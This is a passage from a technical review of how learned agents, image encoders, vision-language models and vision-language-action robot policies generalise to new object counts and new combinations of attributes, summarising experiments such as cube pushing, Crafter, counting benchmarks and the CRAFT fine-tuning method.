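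The linear fall in return is weak support for the theorem, because the theorem limits errors in estimated values and the experiment measured return. The arm pushes one cube at a time, so if episodes have a fixed length and each push takes equally long, the average delay before a cube is pushed grows linearly with the number of cubes. The return would then fall linearly even for an agent that handled every cube perfectly.

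Treating the scene as a set does not guarantee generalisation. Haramati and colleagues describe a function that ignores order but uses only the two objects with the lowest values. It can match the true Q-function exactly in every scene with one or two objects and still be wrong with three.

Their agents had a similar problem when they trained with fewer cubes. The researchers measured how far the worst-placed cube ended up from its goal. Adding one cube beyond the number used in training raised this distance from 0.017 to 0.256 for the agent trained on one cube, from 0.024 to 0.091 for the agent trained on two, and only from 0.034 to 0.051 for the agent trained on three. All three agents had the same architecture, so the difference came from training. The researchers suggest that three cubes get in each other's way often enough for the agent to learn to deal with it.

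The most crowded test had twelve cubes, four in each of three colours, and a goal image with one cube of each colour. An agent trained on three cubes grouped the twelve around the goals of matching colour. Haramati and colleagues show a sample run but give no success rate, so the result shows that the agent can do this but not how reliably.

### Colours the agent had never met

In a separate test with three cubes, an agent trained only on red, green and blue cubes succeeded 92% of the time with those colours. Its success rate fell to 38% with colours new to the policy but familiar to the image encoder, and to 55% with colours new to both.

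Less familiar colours gave a better result, which seems odd. The encoder replaces an unknown colour with the nearest one it knows, turning orange into yellow and pink into purple. This is harmless if the cubes stay distinct, but the agent fails if the encoder gives two cubes the same colour, or if shading makes it give a cube one colour on the table and another in the goal image. Haramati and colleagues conclude that success depends more on which colours appear together than on whether the encoder knows each of them. With three training runs per condition and only a few sets of colours, the less familiar colours may have done better by chance.

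New shapes greatly reduced success only when they changed how objects move. Success fell only to 90% with star-shaped blocks about the same size as the cubes, although the encoder represented them as cubes. It fell to 3% with blocks twice as long and twice as wide.

### Planning with more blocks

Policies extrapolate furthest when they don't have to process images. In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2025) trained policies for planning puzzles described by facts such as "block A is on block B". They used a graph neural network, in which each object repeatedly exchanges information with the facts that mention it. The network applies the same functions to every object, so it accepts any number of them. The policy chooses among possible next states rather than actions, because the list of available actions changes with the objects.

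After training on 4 to 7 blocks, the policy solved all 23 test problems with 8 to 17 blocks. In another puzzle, a robot carries balls between two rooms. With one version of the training method, a policy trained on at most 9 balls solved all 20 problems with 12 to 50 balls.

In a puzzle about collecting spanners to tighten nuts, the policies solved 15 to 18 of 22 problems, and they failed when there were more spanners or nuts than in training. When the researchers replaced the network's estimates of the long-term cost of each state with exact calculations, the resulting policy solved every problem, so the network was capable of representing what the puzzle required. The researchers suspect that training with the original method included too few dead ends, states from which the goal is out of reach.

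In a delivery puzzle, by contrast, the network could not represent whether a package was in a vehicle that was already in the right city. When Ståhlberg and colleagues added that fact to the description, success rose to 91%. It reached 100% when they also changed what the policy optimised. A test with more objects may therefore not distinguish too little experience from too limited a network, although the two need different remedies.

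### Trees in new colours and worlds with more zombies

Crafter is a survival game in which an agent gathers wood, builds tools and fights zombies. In *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game*, Stanić, Tang and colleagues (2022) changed either the appearance or the number of the game's objects. The score is a kind of geometric average over 22 achievements, so rare successes at hard ones count heavily.

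The comparison included four ordinary agents, two of them with memory, and two object-centric agents. One object-centric agent divides the image into square patches and applies attention to them. The other learns a fixed number of slots, each gathering information from the patches.

For the appearance test, common objects such as trees, cows and zombies came in four looks, which differed mainly in colour. The agents mostly saw one look in training, and the test used only the other three. The averages below cover all six agents.

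| Training share of each test look | Average score in training | Average score in test | Best ordinary agent in test | Patch agent in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.3 | 10.3 | 11.6 | 9.7 |
| 16% | 10.4 | 10.7 | 11.4 | 10.6 |
| 8% | 10.8 | 10.1 | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| 4% | 11.1 | 9.7 | 10.2 | 9.4 |
| 2% | 11.2 | 9.2 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 11.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 9.3 |
| 0% | 11.1 | 7.2 | 7.7 | 8.0 |

Stanić and colleagues report that agents generalise fairly well down to a share of 16%. With 52% of objects in the dominant look and 16% in each of the others, the agents lost nothing in the test. The drop at 8% is small, and the researchers tried no mixes between 8% and 16%, so 16% is better read as the lowest tested share without a loss than as a threshold. Going from no exposure to 2% recovers more than half of the lost score, much as a few relocated coins helped the CoinRun agents described earlier.

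The row with no exposure tests extrapolation, since the agents had never seen those looks. They still scored 7.2, which the researchers attribute to chance and to objects that kept their appearance, such as water. The patch agent scores highest in the last three rows, but it leads the best ordinary agent by at most 0.7 points. That lead is uncertain because scores typically varied by about one point between training runs.

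To test numbers, the researchers multiplied or divided the quantities of resources and enemies. The ordinary world has 189 trees and 15 zombies, while the easiest has 764 trees and 3 zombies. This changes the difficulty as well as the count, so a lower score in a harder world doesn't by itself show a failure to generalise. It is better to compare the agent with one of the same kind trained in the ordinary world from the start.

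| Agent | Easy world, trained there | Ordinary world, trained in easy world | Ordinary world, trained there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 13.1 | 8.8 | 10.3 |
| Larger network | 14.5 | 9.8 | 11.3 |
| Standard network with memory | 15.1 | 9.1 | 10.7 |
| Larger network with memory | 15.0 | 9.8 | 12.0 |
| Patch agent | 18.6 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| Slot agent | 13.7 | 8.8 | 10.1 |

The standard network scores 4.3 points lower when it moves to the ordinary world, but only 1.5 of those points are due to its unsuitable training. The patch agent also scores much lower in the ordinary world, yet it does better than if it had trained in that world. An easier world may have let it learn more of the game within the fixed limit of one million steps.

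Across all eight pairs of worlds, the patch agent averaged 11.1 in the test, and the best ordinary agents about 10.2. The slot agent averaged 8.9, the lowest of the six. The patch and slot agents both have an object-centric design, so that label alone predicts little about the score. Crafter also differs from the experiments with lists of objects because its image is always the same size. An ordinary network therefore has weights for the whole image even when the number of zombies is new, although it can still respond poorly to the unfamiliar number.

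### Who supplies the objects?

An obvious objection to this work is that the designer has already done the hard part. Karch and colleagues concede that engineers wrote their object descriptions, and the planning policies need a complete symbolic description of each state and a model of which states can follow it. An agent that receives a list of objects doesn't have to separate the objects and bind features to them, as a policy working from pixels does.

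The cube experiments address part of this, since their encoder learned to find objects without labels. But the encoder had trained on images with six cubes, so the six-cube test was new only to the policy. Training also used the cubes' true positions in the simulator to compute the agent's reward. When Haramati and colleagues computed the reward from images instead, success with three cubes fell from 92% to 58%.

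They also tried Slot Attention as the encoder, but it often put two cubes into a single slot. The agent then pushed both cubes to the midpoint between their goals, and its success rate with two cubes was close to zero. The encoder that worked had 24 particles, each with only four numbers to describe appearance, which kept two cubes from sharing a particle. Separating the objects therefore depended on design choices as well as on learning.

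Supporters can reply that the supplied structure leaves the policy plenty to learn. The policy is built to treat a scene as a set of objects that all follow the same rules, but it must still learn how to push a cube and which one to push first. The agents trained on one cube had this structure and still failed with two. The twelve-cube run also had twice as many cubes as the encoder's training images, so the count was new to both the encoder and the policy.

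The reply rebuts the claim that the designer has built in the solution, but it is less convincing as a defence of the method for cluttered, realistic scenes. In Crafter, agents that had to learn which pixels form an object did worse than agents with fixed patches. The patches may have helped mainly by leaving fewer pieces to attend to. Stanić and colleagues suggest that patches can match the game's objects, which are all the same size. But an object is about seven pixels wide, and the slot agent did best with patches 16 pixels wide, so each patch covered parts of several objects.

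### When the instruction names a number

None of these experiments requires an agent to act on a stated number. The cube agents receive a goal image, the Crafter agents receive no instruction, and the instruction "grasp red cat" requires only one cat. The reward network of Karch and colleagues determines success with a logical "or", which is true if any object satisfies the goal. This "or" is the maximum in the earlier calculation, and it gives the same result for one red cat as for five.

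The determiner task of Lin, Kumar and Tan comes closer because it uses words such as "few" and "many". However, it tested only familiar quantities, and the agent only had to reach the right group.

An instruction such as "pick two red blocks" requires the agent to stop after the second block, so it must either remember what it has picked or be able to see it. The test also needs rooms with three or more red blocks, because a policy that ignores "two" and picks up every red block would score perfectly in rooms that contain exactly two. A policy built on a pretrained vision-language model would also depend on how well that model counts.

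## Image encoders and vision-language models on unseen combinations

The cube-pushing agents in the previous section sometimes failed because their image encoder represented two cubes as the same colour. An encoder turns pixels into features, the numbers that the rest of the network uses. If the features for an object are wrong, the policy chooses its movements from wrong information, and more practice at moving may not help.

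Researchers have looked for such errors mostly in networks that redraw, label or count the objects in an image, rather than in policies. None of the experiments in this section measures actions, so any conclusion about policies is an inference. That inference is strongest for a policy that keeps a pretrained encoder frozen and trains only the layers after it, because those layers cannot recover information the encoder has discarded. It is weaker for a policy that continues to train its encoder.

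### Squares that come back as ellipses

Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, gave a network two images and a request to copy one attribute from the second image to the first. If the first image showed a heart on the left and the second showed a square, the network had to answer the request "shape" by drawing a square on the left. An encoder turned each image into a short list of features, the network mixed the two lists according to the request, and a decoder drew the result.

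This task encourages the network to use a separate feature for each attribute, and most of the networks learned to do so. Many researchers had hoped that such features, known as disentangled, would lead to combinatorial generalisation. An earlier study by Montero and others had found that networks with disentangled features generalised when training left out one combination of all the attributes, such as a square of one size at one angle in one place, but failed when training left out a whole range of combinations, such as every square on the right. The 2022 study concentrated on leaving out ranges.

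| Images | Left out of training | Result on the missing images |
|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes | Squares in the right half | Right place, wrong shape |
| Coloured solids | Pills in blues and purples | Right colour, wrong shape |
| Objects at different heights | Cylinders in half of the height range | Right height, wrong shape |
| Circles only | Circles in the middle | Correct |
| Triangles and squares | Squares in the middle | Wrong |
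| Coloured solids | Warm floors with cold walls | Correct |
| Objects on coloured backgrounds | Cylinders and spheres on salmon | Correct |

If the network draws a square on the right incorrectly, the encoder may have represented it as an ellipse, or the encoder may have represented it correctly and the decoder may be unable to draw it there. Montero and colleagues identified the feature that tracked each attribute and plotted the missing combinations on those features. For the flat shapes and the coloured solids, the missing combinations overlapped with familiar ones, so the encoder had already represented them incorrectly.

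Two more experiments tested the encoder without a decoder trained on the same restricted images. In one, the researchers removed the decoder and trained the encoder to output the true value of each attribute. In the other, they trained a complete network on all the combinations, froze its decoder, and trained a new encoder with the usual images left out. Both encoders failed on the missing combinations. So the encoder alone can cause the failure, although a decoder might also fail if given correct features for a combination it had never produced.

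The encoder without a decoder is the clearest evidence that disentangled features are not enough for combinatorial generalisation. It had exactly one output per attribute but still failed on the combinations missing from training. Features that are separate for every combination in training can stop being separate for a new one.

Montero and colleagues explain which tests the networks passed by whether the attributes being combined share pixels. Floor colour and wall colour affect different parts of the image, so a network can learn each one separately. Shape and position together determine whether a given pixel is black or white, so the network has to learn how they interact. The colour and shape of a single object also share pixels. The amount of missing data doesn't explain the results. If positions are evenly spread, leaving out circles in the middle removes about 9% of the images and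 leaving out only the squares there removes about 4.5%, but the networks failed the test that removed fewer images.

Montero and colleagues conclude that a network needs a causal model of how attributes produce an image. Their results fit this idea but don't test it directly, because none of their networks both had such a model and succeeded. One network designed to capture dependencies between attributes still failed when the attributes shared pixels.

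Whether an encoder's error matters to a policy depends on the task. The cube-pushing agents' encoder mistook star-shaped blocks for cubes, but this did little harm because the two move in much the same way. With the same error, an agent choosing between a star and a cube of the same colour would have to guess.

### More images or more combinations

These networks were small and learned from artificial images, so they may have needed more data. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) compared adding more images of the same combinations with adding new combinations. Each image had two labelled attributes with n possible values each, and each value appeared in training with k values of the other attribute. They trained a standard image network from scratch to identify both values.

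With n = 3 and k = 2, training covers six of the nine combinations. The networks were almost perfect on these six but less accurate on the other three. The drop in accuracy depended heavily on the attribute. It was about 78% for handwritten digits in new colours, but only 3% for the orientation of a flat shape.

To test the effect of more images, Uselis and colleagues set k to 1 and increased the training set from 7,500 images to 30,000, or to as many as 120,000 for the flat shapes. Accuracy on new combinations remained 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones. However, k = 1 gives a diagonal training set, in which each value appears with only one partner. A network that always gives two labels that went together in training, such as "red" and "cube", can get at most one right on a new combination, so its average accuracy can't exceed 50%, however many images it sees. The experiment shows that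 more images cannot replace missing combinations, but not how much they would help if each value had several partners.

Adding combinations helped much more:

| Share of combinations in training | Features | Accuracy on new combinations (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Don't reliably distinguish the values | About chance |
| 25% to 75% | Distinguish the values | 60% to 80% |
| Above 75% | Also close to a sum of one part per attribute | Above 90% on most datasets |

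These scores are optimistic, because the researchers chose the best version of each network by its accuracy on the test combinations. They also seem to conflict with the results of Montero and colleagues, whose networks failed when training left out squares in the right half of the image but still covered five-sixths of the pairs of shape and position. A likely reason is that Uselis and colleagues left out the same number of partners for every value, while Montero and colleagues removed one shape from an entire half of the image. Uselis and colleagues' networks also had an easier task, since they chose a label from a short list rather than redrawing a picture.

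A readout is a final layer that turns features into answers by taking weighted sums. Uselis and colleagues also prove that if the features are exactly a sum of one part per attribute, a readout needs only two partners per value to handle every new combination. The pairings must still link all the values, as in the earlier points game.

Pretrained encoders generalise partly to unseen combinations. When each attribute value appeared with two partners in training, the best encoder in each 2025 test recognised at least one attribute with more than 90% accuracy, but no encoder was reliable on every attribute. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, did best on shape. All the pretrained encoders beat networks trained from scratch, and all improved when the classifier on top of them was trained on more combinations.

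Uselis and colleagues found that most of the adjective-noun pairs they examined never occurred together in LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images. For a robot policy with a frozen encoder, this suggests that pretraining reduces the number of combinations the robot has to practise but doesn't remove the need for variety. Uselis and colleagues tested classifiers, so their results can't show how many combinations a robot would need.

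### Four corners of a rectangle

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) worked out what features must look like for a readout to handle new combinations reliably. Suppose each object is a red or blue cube or ball, and the encoder maps each of the four combinations to a point. Under the paper's assumptions, the four points must form a rectangle. Changing red to blue must move the point the same distance in the same direction for cubes and balls, and this move must be at right angles to the move from cube to ball.

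The right angle follows from the strict requirement that the readout give the same confidence for each object whichever permitted set of combinations it trained on. A slanted example shows what this requirement adds. The red cube is at (0, 0), the red ball at (1, 0), the blue cube at (0.5, 1) and the blue ball at (1.5, 1). A readout is trained to separate red from blue with the widest possible margin, and is scaled so that the nearest training examples score −1 for red and +1 for blue.

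The blue ball scores +1 in the test when it is missing from training, while the blue cube scores only 0.2 when it is missing instead. Both answers are correct, so slanted features can still support recombination, but the readout's confidence depends on which object was missing. Uselis and colleagues call the requirement of equal confidence an idealisation, and prove the theorem only for attributes with two values.

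They then measured how close real encoders come to this structure. In the 2026 tests, a sum of one part per attribute explained 40% to 60% of the relevant variation in pretrained encoders' features, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Changing different attributes shifted the features in nearly perpendicular directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.09 to 0.12 (zero is perpendicular), compared with 0.32 for an untrained encoder.

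Encoders whose features were closer to a sum also did better on new combinations. This is a correlation, so better training may have improved both. Robot designers could still use this closeness as a quick way to compare encoders before training a policy, though the study did not test whether it predicts a robot's success.

### What a readout from fixed features can recombine

Even if an encoder keeps colour and shape separate, the readout may combine them wrongly. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, by Samuel Lippl and Kimberly Stachenfeld, gives an exact analysis of a simplified case in which the features stay fixed and training adjusts only the readout. It also assumes that the similarity between two objects' features depends only on how many attribute values the objects share.

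For objects with two attributes, such as colour and shape, the similarity is 1 between identical objects, 0 between objects with nothing in common, and s between objects that share one value, where s is between 0 and 0.5. At s = 0.5, the features describe colour and shape separately. As s decreases, more of the features respond only to particular combinations, such as "red cube".

Suppose the readout has trained on a red cube, a red ball and a blue cube. Gradient descent, the usual training method, gives these three objects weights A, B and C. The score of any object is then the sum of its similarities to the three, each multiplied by that object's weight. For the missing blue ball, this gives

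score(blue ball) = 0 × A + s × B + s × C

The term with B comes from the shared shape and the term with C from the shared colour. There is no term for "blue ball" as a unit, because no training object was a blue ball. This is the theorem for two attributes. The readout can fit any answers in training, but its answer for a new combination is always a colour part plus a shape part.

Now let the question be "Is it red?", with +1 for yes and −1 for no. Fitting the three training answers exactly requires

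A + sB + sC = 1  
sA + B = 1  
sA + C = −1

Adding the last two equations gives B + C = −2sA. Putting this into the first gives A = 1 / (1 − 2s²), so

score(blue ball) = s(B + C) = −2s² / (1 − 2s²)

The correct answer is −1. The readout gives −1 if s = 0.5, −0.47 if s = 0.4 and −0.14 if s = 0.25. The sign is always right, but the output moves towards zero as the features become more specific to combinations. One reason is that the readout stores part of each training answer under the whole combination, which doesn't help with a new one. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. Another reason is a shortcut that arises because the only ball in training was red, so "ball" counts slightly in favour of "red".

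Such a readout fails when the task is to accept red cubes and blue balls but reject red balls and blue cubes. The training answers are now +1, −1 and −1, and the correct answer for the blue ball is +1, but the readout gives −3 if s = 0.5 and −1.65 if s = 0.4. No learner could infer this rule from three examples, but the theorem still applies when there are more colours and shapes and the training data do determine the rule. A readout from fixed features of this kind can't recombine attributes when one reverses the effect of another, as the direction of a car reversed the meaning of "right".

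Ordinary deep networks showed some of the same problems. In one task, they had to add two hidden numbers, each represented by a type of image. The theory predicts that the answers for new pairs will be too small by a factor of

p × s / (1 + (p − 2) × s)

where p is the number of complete rows and columns in training. With s = 0.4, the factor is 0.67 for one row and one column and 0.89 for four of each. Networks trained on digits and photographs also gave answers that were too small, and larger training sets reduced the error. The match is only qualitative, because the features of these networks changed during training.

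The networks also took shortcuts on the task where a cue tells the learner which of two features to respond to. They did worse than chance on new combinations when the cue alone predicted two-thirds of the training answers, but better than chance when it predicted nine-sixteenths.

Changing the features during training can remove the limit. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained networks from small initial weights, which makes the features change a lot. These networks could infer that A and C belong to the same group because A matches B and B matches C, which networks with fixed features couldn't do. This suggests that training a policy's encoder as well as its readout could help. It could also hurt, since Montero and colleagues' encoders learned the wrong features for combinations missing from training.

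### Conditions that guarantee success

*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) proposes conditions under which correct answers in training guarantee correct answers on new combinations. The network must compute its answer in the same steps as the task, and each intermediate result must contain just enough information to distinguish the cases that matter.

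Li's small example has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Training leaves out 100 and 110. The network turns the first two inputs into an intermediate value, then combines this with the third input. Training includes 001, 011, 101 and 111, whose answers are 1, 0, 0 and 1. So when the third input is 1, the pairs 01 and 10 for the first two inputs give the same answer, and 00 gives a different one.

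If the intermediate result can take only two values, 01 and 10 must give the same value. Training includes 010, whose answer is 1, so the network must also answer 1 for 100, which is correct. The same reasoning determines the answer for 110. The network got both missing cases right in all 25 runs when all the conditions were in place, but got both wrong every time when any one condition was missing.

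Li describes the conditions as necessary and sufficient, but they are necessary only for *provable* success. The proof assumes that success can be guaranteed only if every part of the network has already received in training the inputs it will get in the test. A network that doesn't meet the conditions may still generalise. The designer also has to know the right steps in advance, which is realistic for three bits but much harder for a camera image and a spoken instruction.

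### Two objects in one picture

The experiments with sums mostly concern one object at a time. A picture with two objects also requires binding, which means keeping track of which colour belongs to which shape. If an encoder adds up its parts for every colour and shape in the picture, the total loses these pairings, just as the unpaired list of values described earlier does. Adding parts makes it easy to recombine the attributes of one object, but it can cause errors with two unless the network keeps separate features for each. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that a simple list of attributes doesn't capture binding.

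Vision-language models, which take images and text, can match attributes to the wrong objects. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for these models, describes attribute swapping, in which a model shown a red cube and a blue sphere may accept the caption "a blue cube and a red sphere". It also reports that many models misinterpret negated statements, as Hill and colleagues' agents did with "not".

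A policy built on such a model could have the same problem and reach for the blue cube when asked for the red one. But matching a caption to an image is a different task from choosing an object, and training on robot data may change how the model connects words to objects. A direct test would give the policy the same instruction in two scenes with the same colours and shapes, paired differently. If it chose the cube in both scenes despite the change in the cube's colour, the colour word would not be affecting its choice.

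### Counting what the encoder has seen

A policy told to pick two red blocks also needs a model that can count. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) tested ten vision-language models on simple, controlled images. The models had significant difficulty counting, especially when an image mixed several types of object in different sizes and colours.

*Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) suggests that such errors come mainly from the cue in the prompt that specifies which objects to count, and less from difficulty in combining attributes. The study varied the prompt's wording and the objects' appearance and number. The models could attend to the right objects and still fail to count them. The study tested only open-source models, and both benchmarks predate the models released in 2026, so their results may not hold for the newest systems.

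*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) looked for the stage at which the count is lost. A model was trained to count up to 99 characters in text and up to 49 black stones in pictures of a Go board. It counted perfectly across the whole text range, but its accuracy on pictures fell to almost zero as soon as there were 50 stones. Its training had included the number 50 in text but no pictures with 50 stones, so the visual task required extrapolation.

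A linear probe, a simple readout trained to recover the count from the encoder's image features, still gave the correct number for counts above 49. The error arose later, in the language decoder, which produces the answer. There, the information about quantity faded from layer to layer. In Montero and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the encoder's features were already wrong.

Robots rarely have to count 50 objects, so where the collapse happened matters more for policies than the collapse itself. A vision-language-action model that produces movements through the same decoder might lose a count that its encoder captured correctly, and a better encoder would not fix that. Probing such a policy for the number of red blocks, both in its image features and just before it chooses a movement, would show whether the count is lost in between.

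## Robot policies asked to pair colours in new ways

A robot that can pick up a blue cube and can put things on a green plate may still be unable to put a blue cube on a green plate. In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies on demonstrations of four pairings, each matching a cube to a plate of the same colour, and then tested them on the other twelve. The policies almost always succeeded with the familiar pairings but, after standard training, usually failed with the new ones. Such policies may lack the ability to recombine what they have learned, or training may have taught them to infer the task from the picture and ignore the words.

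### The parts of a vision-language-action model

All the policies in this experiment are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which join two networks. The larger network, the backbone, is a pretrained vision-language model that turns camera images and an instruction into features. The smaller network, the action expert, turns those features into movements. For example, *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines a backbone of about two billion weights with an action expert of about 100 million.

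Early VLA models produced movements one token at a time, as a language model produces text. Most newer ones output a "chunk" of continuous movements. Yang and colleagues' policies predict 20 steps, carry out the first 10, and then predict again from new images.

The action expert learns by flow matching, a method that turns random noise into an action. In training, it receives a mixture of the two,

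mixture = (1 − t) × noise + t × action

with t between 0 and 1, and has to predict the direction from noise to action, which is action − noise. If the noise is 0.8 and the demonstrated value is 0.2, the correct prediction is −0.6. In use, ten steps of −0.06 would then turn 0.8 into 0.2.

A VLA model first trains on large collections of robot recordings. One such collection, DROID, contains 78,544 recordings of a single type of arm in 564 scenes. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a particular robot, its cameras and its tasks, often with only a few dozen demonstrations of each task.

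Yang and colleagues compared three ways of fine-tuning, all of which train the action expert fully. Full fine-tuning also changes every weight in the backbone. LoRA keeps the backbone's original weights and adds a small correction to them. For a matrix of 2,048 × 2,048 weights, a correction of the size they used has 65,536 adjustable numbers, 1.6% as many as the matrix itself. The third method freezes the backbone.

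### Four pairings shown, twelve requested

The simulated table holds four cubes, coloured red, blue, green and yellow, and four plates in the same colours. For each same-colour pairing, a person steered the arm through 50 demonstrations. The test used new starting positions, with 50 trials per pairing and three repetitions. The models were Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. Each cell below gives the success rate on familiar pairings, then on new ones.

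| Fine-tuning | π0.5 | π0 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100.0% / 8.4% | 100.0% / 2.8% | 98.8% / 1.1% |
| LoRA | 100.0% / 46.3% | 97.5% / 1.0% | 97.8% / 2.6% |
| Frozen backbone | 99.0% / 21.1% | 48.2% / 3.0% | 92.3% / 2.2% |

A policy that chose a cube and a plate at random, and handled them perfectly, would succeed in one trial out of 16, or 6.25%. Two of the three models did worse than that after full fine-tuning. This suggests that they favoured the familiar pairings, because a policy that always matched the colours would score 100% on those and zero on the rest.

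In a longer task, the robot also had to press a button after placing the cube. Each of the three objects could be red or blue, and the demonstrations showed only the all-red and all-blue combinations, leaving six for the test. After full fine-tuning, the models succeeded at least 97.7% of the time on the two familiar combinations and at most 1.1% of the time on the other six.

### When the picture makes the words redundant

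Yang and colleagues attribute much of the failure to a vision shortcut, in which the policy uses the image as a substitute for the instruction. Xu and colleagues give the reasoning in terms of information. Let H be the number of bits needed, on average, to work out the instruction once the image is known. The best policy that ignores the instruction then has a training loss at most H above that of the best policy that reads it:

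loss without words ≤ loss with words + H

If each scene in the data nearly always comes with the same instruction, H is close to zero and training hardly penalises a policy for ignoring the words. Xu and colleagues argue that training tends to find such a policy because it is simpler, though the inequality doesn't prove that it will.

In the cube task, H falls from 2 bits to zero during an episode. The demonstrators performed all four pairings from the same 50 starting scenes, so all four instructions are equally likely given the opening image, and a policy that ignored the words could not have reached 100%. Once the arm is clearly heading for the blue cube, only one instruction is consistent with the training data. The policy therefore has to use one colour word at the start and can take everything else from the picture. Each cube also started in the same quarter of the table as its matching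 plate, so the policy could find the plate by location instead of colour.

This account predicts that a policy will pick up the correct cube and then put it on the plate of the same colour. Yang and colleagues show a real-robot example in which a fully fine-tuned π0.5 did this when told to put the blue cube on the green plate. When they took an image from the middle of a movement and changed only the instruction, the fully fine-tuned policy's predicted movements for the four colours largely overlapped. They illustrate this with one image from picking and one from placing, which is direct evidence of the overlap but does not measure how often it happens.

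Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, measured the same tendency by removing the instructions from LIBERO, a widely used collection of simulated tabletop tasks. Without an instruction, π0.5 still completed the expected task in 51.7% of trials, compared with 96.9% with one. In LIBERO-Goal, a part of the collection where all ten tasks share one scene, its success rate fell from 98.0% to 10.2%, about what a policy would score by always doing the same task.

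Fang and colleagues then gave new instructions that could be carried out in the familiar scenes. Averaged over four groups of such tasks, π0.5 completed the new task in 13.2% of trials and the old training task in 60.9%. Many of the new targets had only been background objects in training, so missing skills could explain part of the low score. But in one group, removing the old target from the scene raised success on the same new instructions from 24.4% to 54.4%, so the policy could evidently carry out many of these tasks when the old target was absent.

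### Borrowing the movement from another demonstration

One way to break the link between picture and task is counterfactual supervision, which trains the policy on the same image with a different instruction. For example, an image of the arm carrying a blue cube towards the blue plate would be paired with an instruction other than the original. Nobody has demonstrated the right movement for the new pair, so CRAFT, the method Yang and colleagues propose, takes a movement from elsewhere in the data.

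1. The method keeps the image but changes the instruction to "pick the blue cube and place it on the green plate".
2. It determines which skill the new instruction requires at this moment, namely placing something on the green plate.
3. It finds a demonstration of that skill. In these data, the arm will be carrying a green cube.
4. It computes "skill features" from the original image and the changed instruction, and "state features" from the image in the borrowed demonstration.
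5. It gives both to the action expert and uses the borrowed movement as the correct answer.

The borrowed movement would be wrong for the original image, because the arm and the cube are in different places. Since the method separates skill features from state features, it can take the positions from the borrowed scene's state features, and the skill features only have to encode "place on the green plate". This part of training holds the state features and the action expert fixed, so the error can shrink only if the skill features change. They must encode "green plate" even though the image they come from shows a blue cube in the gripper.

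Sometimes a changed instruction should leave the movement alone. While the arm is still reaching for the blue cube, it makes no difference which plate comes next. In these cases, CRAFT changes the plate in the instruction and keeps the original movement as the target. A further term compares skill features from different demonstrations. Features from another demonstration of the same skill should predict the movement better than features from a different skill. The full training loss is

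loss = demonstrations + 0.03 × skill comparison + 1 × changed instructions

With CRAFT, success on the twelve new pairings rose to 84.2% for π0.5, 64.3% for π0 and 72.1% for GR00T. On the six new combinations of the three-step task, it rose to 62.6%, 40.7% and 31.9%. Success on familiar combinations stayed at 94% or higher.

The test on a real robot arm used 20 demonstrations of each same-colour pairing. Fully fine-tuned π0.5 succeeded in 9 of 60 trials with new pairings, and in 43 of 60 with CRAFT. Each version succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with familiar pairings.

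Yang and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter by adding the training terms in stages, while keeping the separate skill and state features throughout. The table shows success on new pairings.

| Terms added to the demonstrations | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| Skill comparison | 0.3% | 6.1% |
| Skill comparison, and instructions that keep the current skill | 0.4% | 5.3% |
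| Skill comparison, and instructions that change the current skill | 14.7% | 12.1% |
| All three | 84.2% | 72.1% |

Separating the features by design achieves almost nothing. The large jump in the last row makes sense if the two kinds of changed instruction correct errors in different steps, because a trial counts as a success only if the arm both takes the right cube and chooses the right plate. A policy that always took the right cube and then chose the plate of the same colour would still score zero. The experiment doesn't test both kinds of changed instruction without the skill-comparison term, so it doesn't show whether that term is necessary.

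### How much the twelve pairings prove

The four demonstrated pairings form a diagonal training set, so poor results on the other twelve don't show that a VLA model can't form new combinations. The result for π0.5 with LoRA also counts against that conclusion. Starting from the same pretrained model and using the same 200 demonstrations, π0.5 reached 46.3% with LoRA and 8.4% with full fine-tuning, because LoRA changed the backbone less. Something in the pretraining must have helped with the new pairings, and full fine-tuning seems to have largely erased or overridden it. The model may only have seen similar pairings during pretraining.

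However, the diagonal doesn't fully explain the failures. Yang and colleagues also tested four published policies, already fine-tuned on LIBERO, on new pairings of object and destination in the LIBERO-Goal scene. The training tasks in that scene put a bowl on a cabinet, a plate and a stove, and a wine bottle on the same cabinet and on a rack. Because both objects go on the cabinet, a policy that added an object part to a destination part would have enough information to put the bottle on the plate or the stove.

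| New task | π0 | π0.5 | π0-FAST | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine bottle on the plate | 6.0% | 52.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wine bottle on the stove | 2.0% | 77.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Cream cheese on the cabinet | 0.0% | 78.7% | 7.3% | 6.7% |
| Cream cheese on the plate | 4.0% | 24.7% | 88.0% | 0.7% |
| Cream cheese on the stove | 2.7% | 22.0% | 1.3% | 2.7% |

Three of the four policies almost never completed the two tasks with the bottle. In LIBERO-Goal, the cream cheese went only into the bowl, so it has no such link. Yet π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs tokens, put it on the plate 88% of the time. The comparison is rough because it covers only five tasks, but a single link between two groups of pairings did not guarantee success.

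When the policies erred, they again tended to perform tasks from training. In 38.4% of its trials, π0.5 completed a training task with the instructed object but a different destination, such as putting the bottle on the rack when the instruction named the stove. π0's usual error, at 48.8%, was to complete a training task with the instructed destination but a different object.

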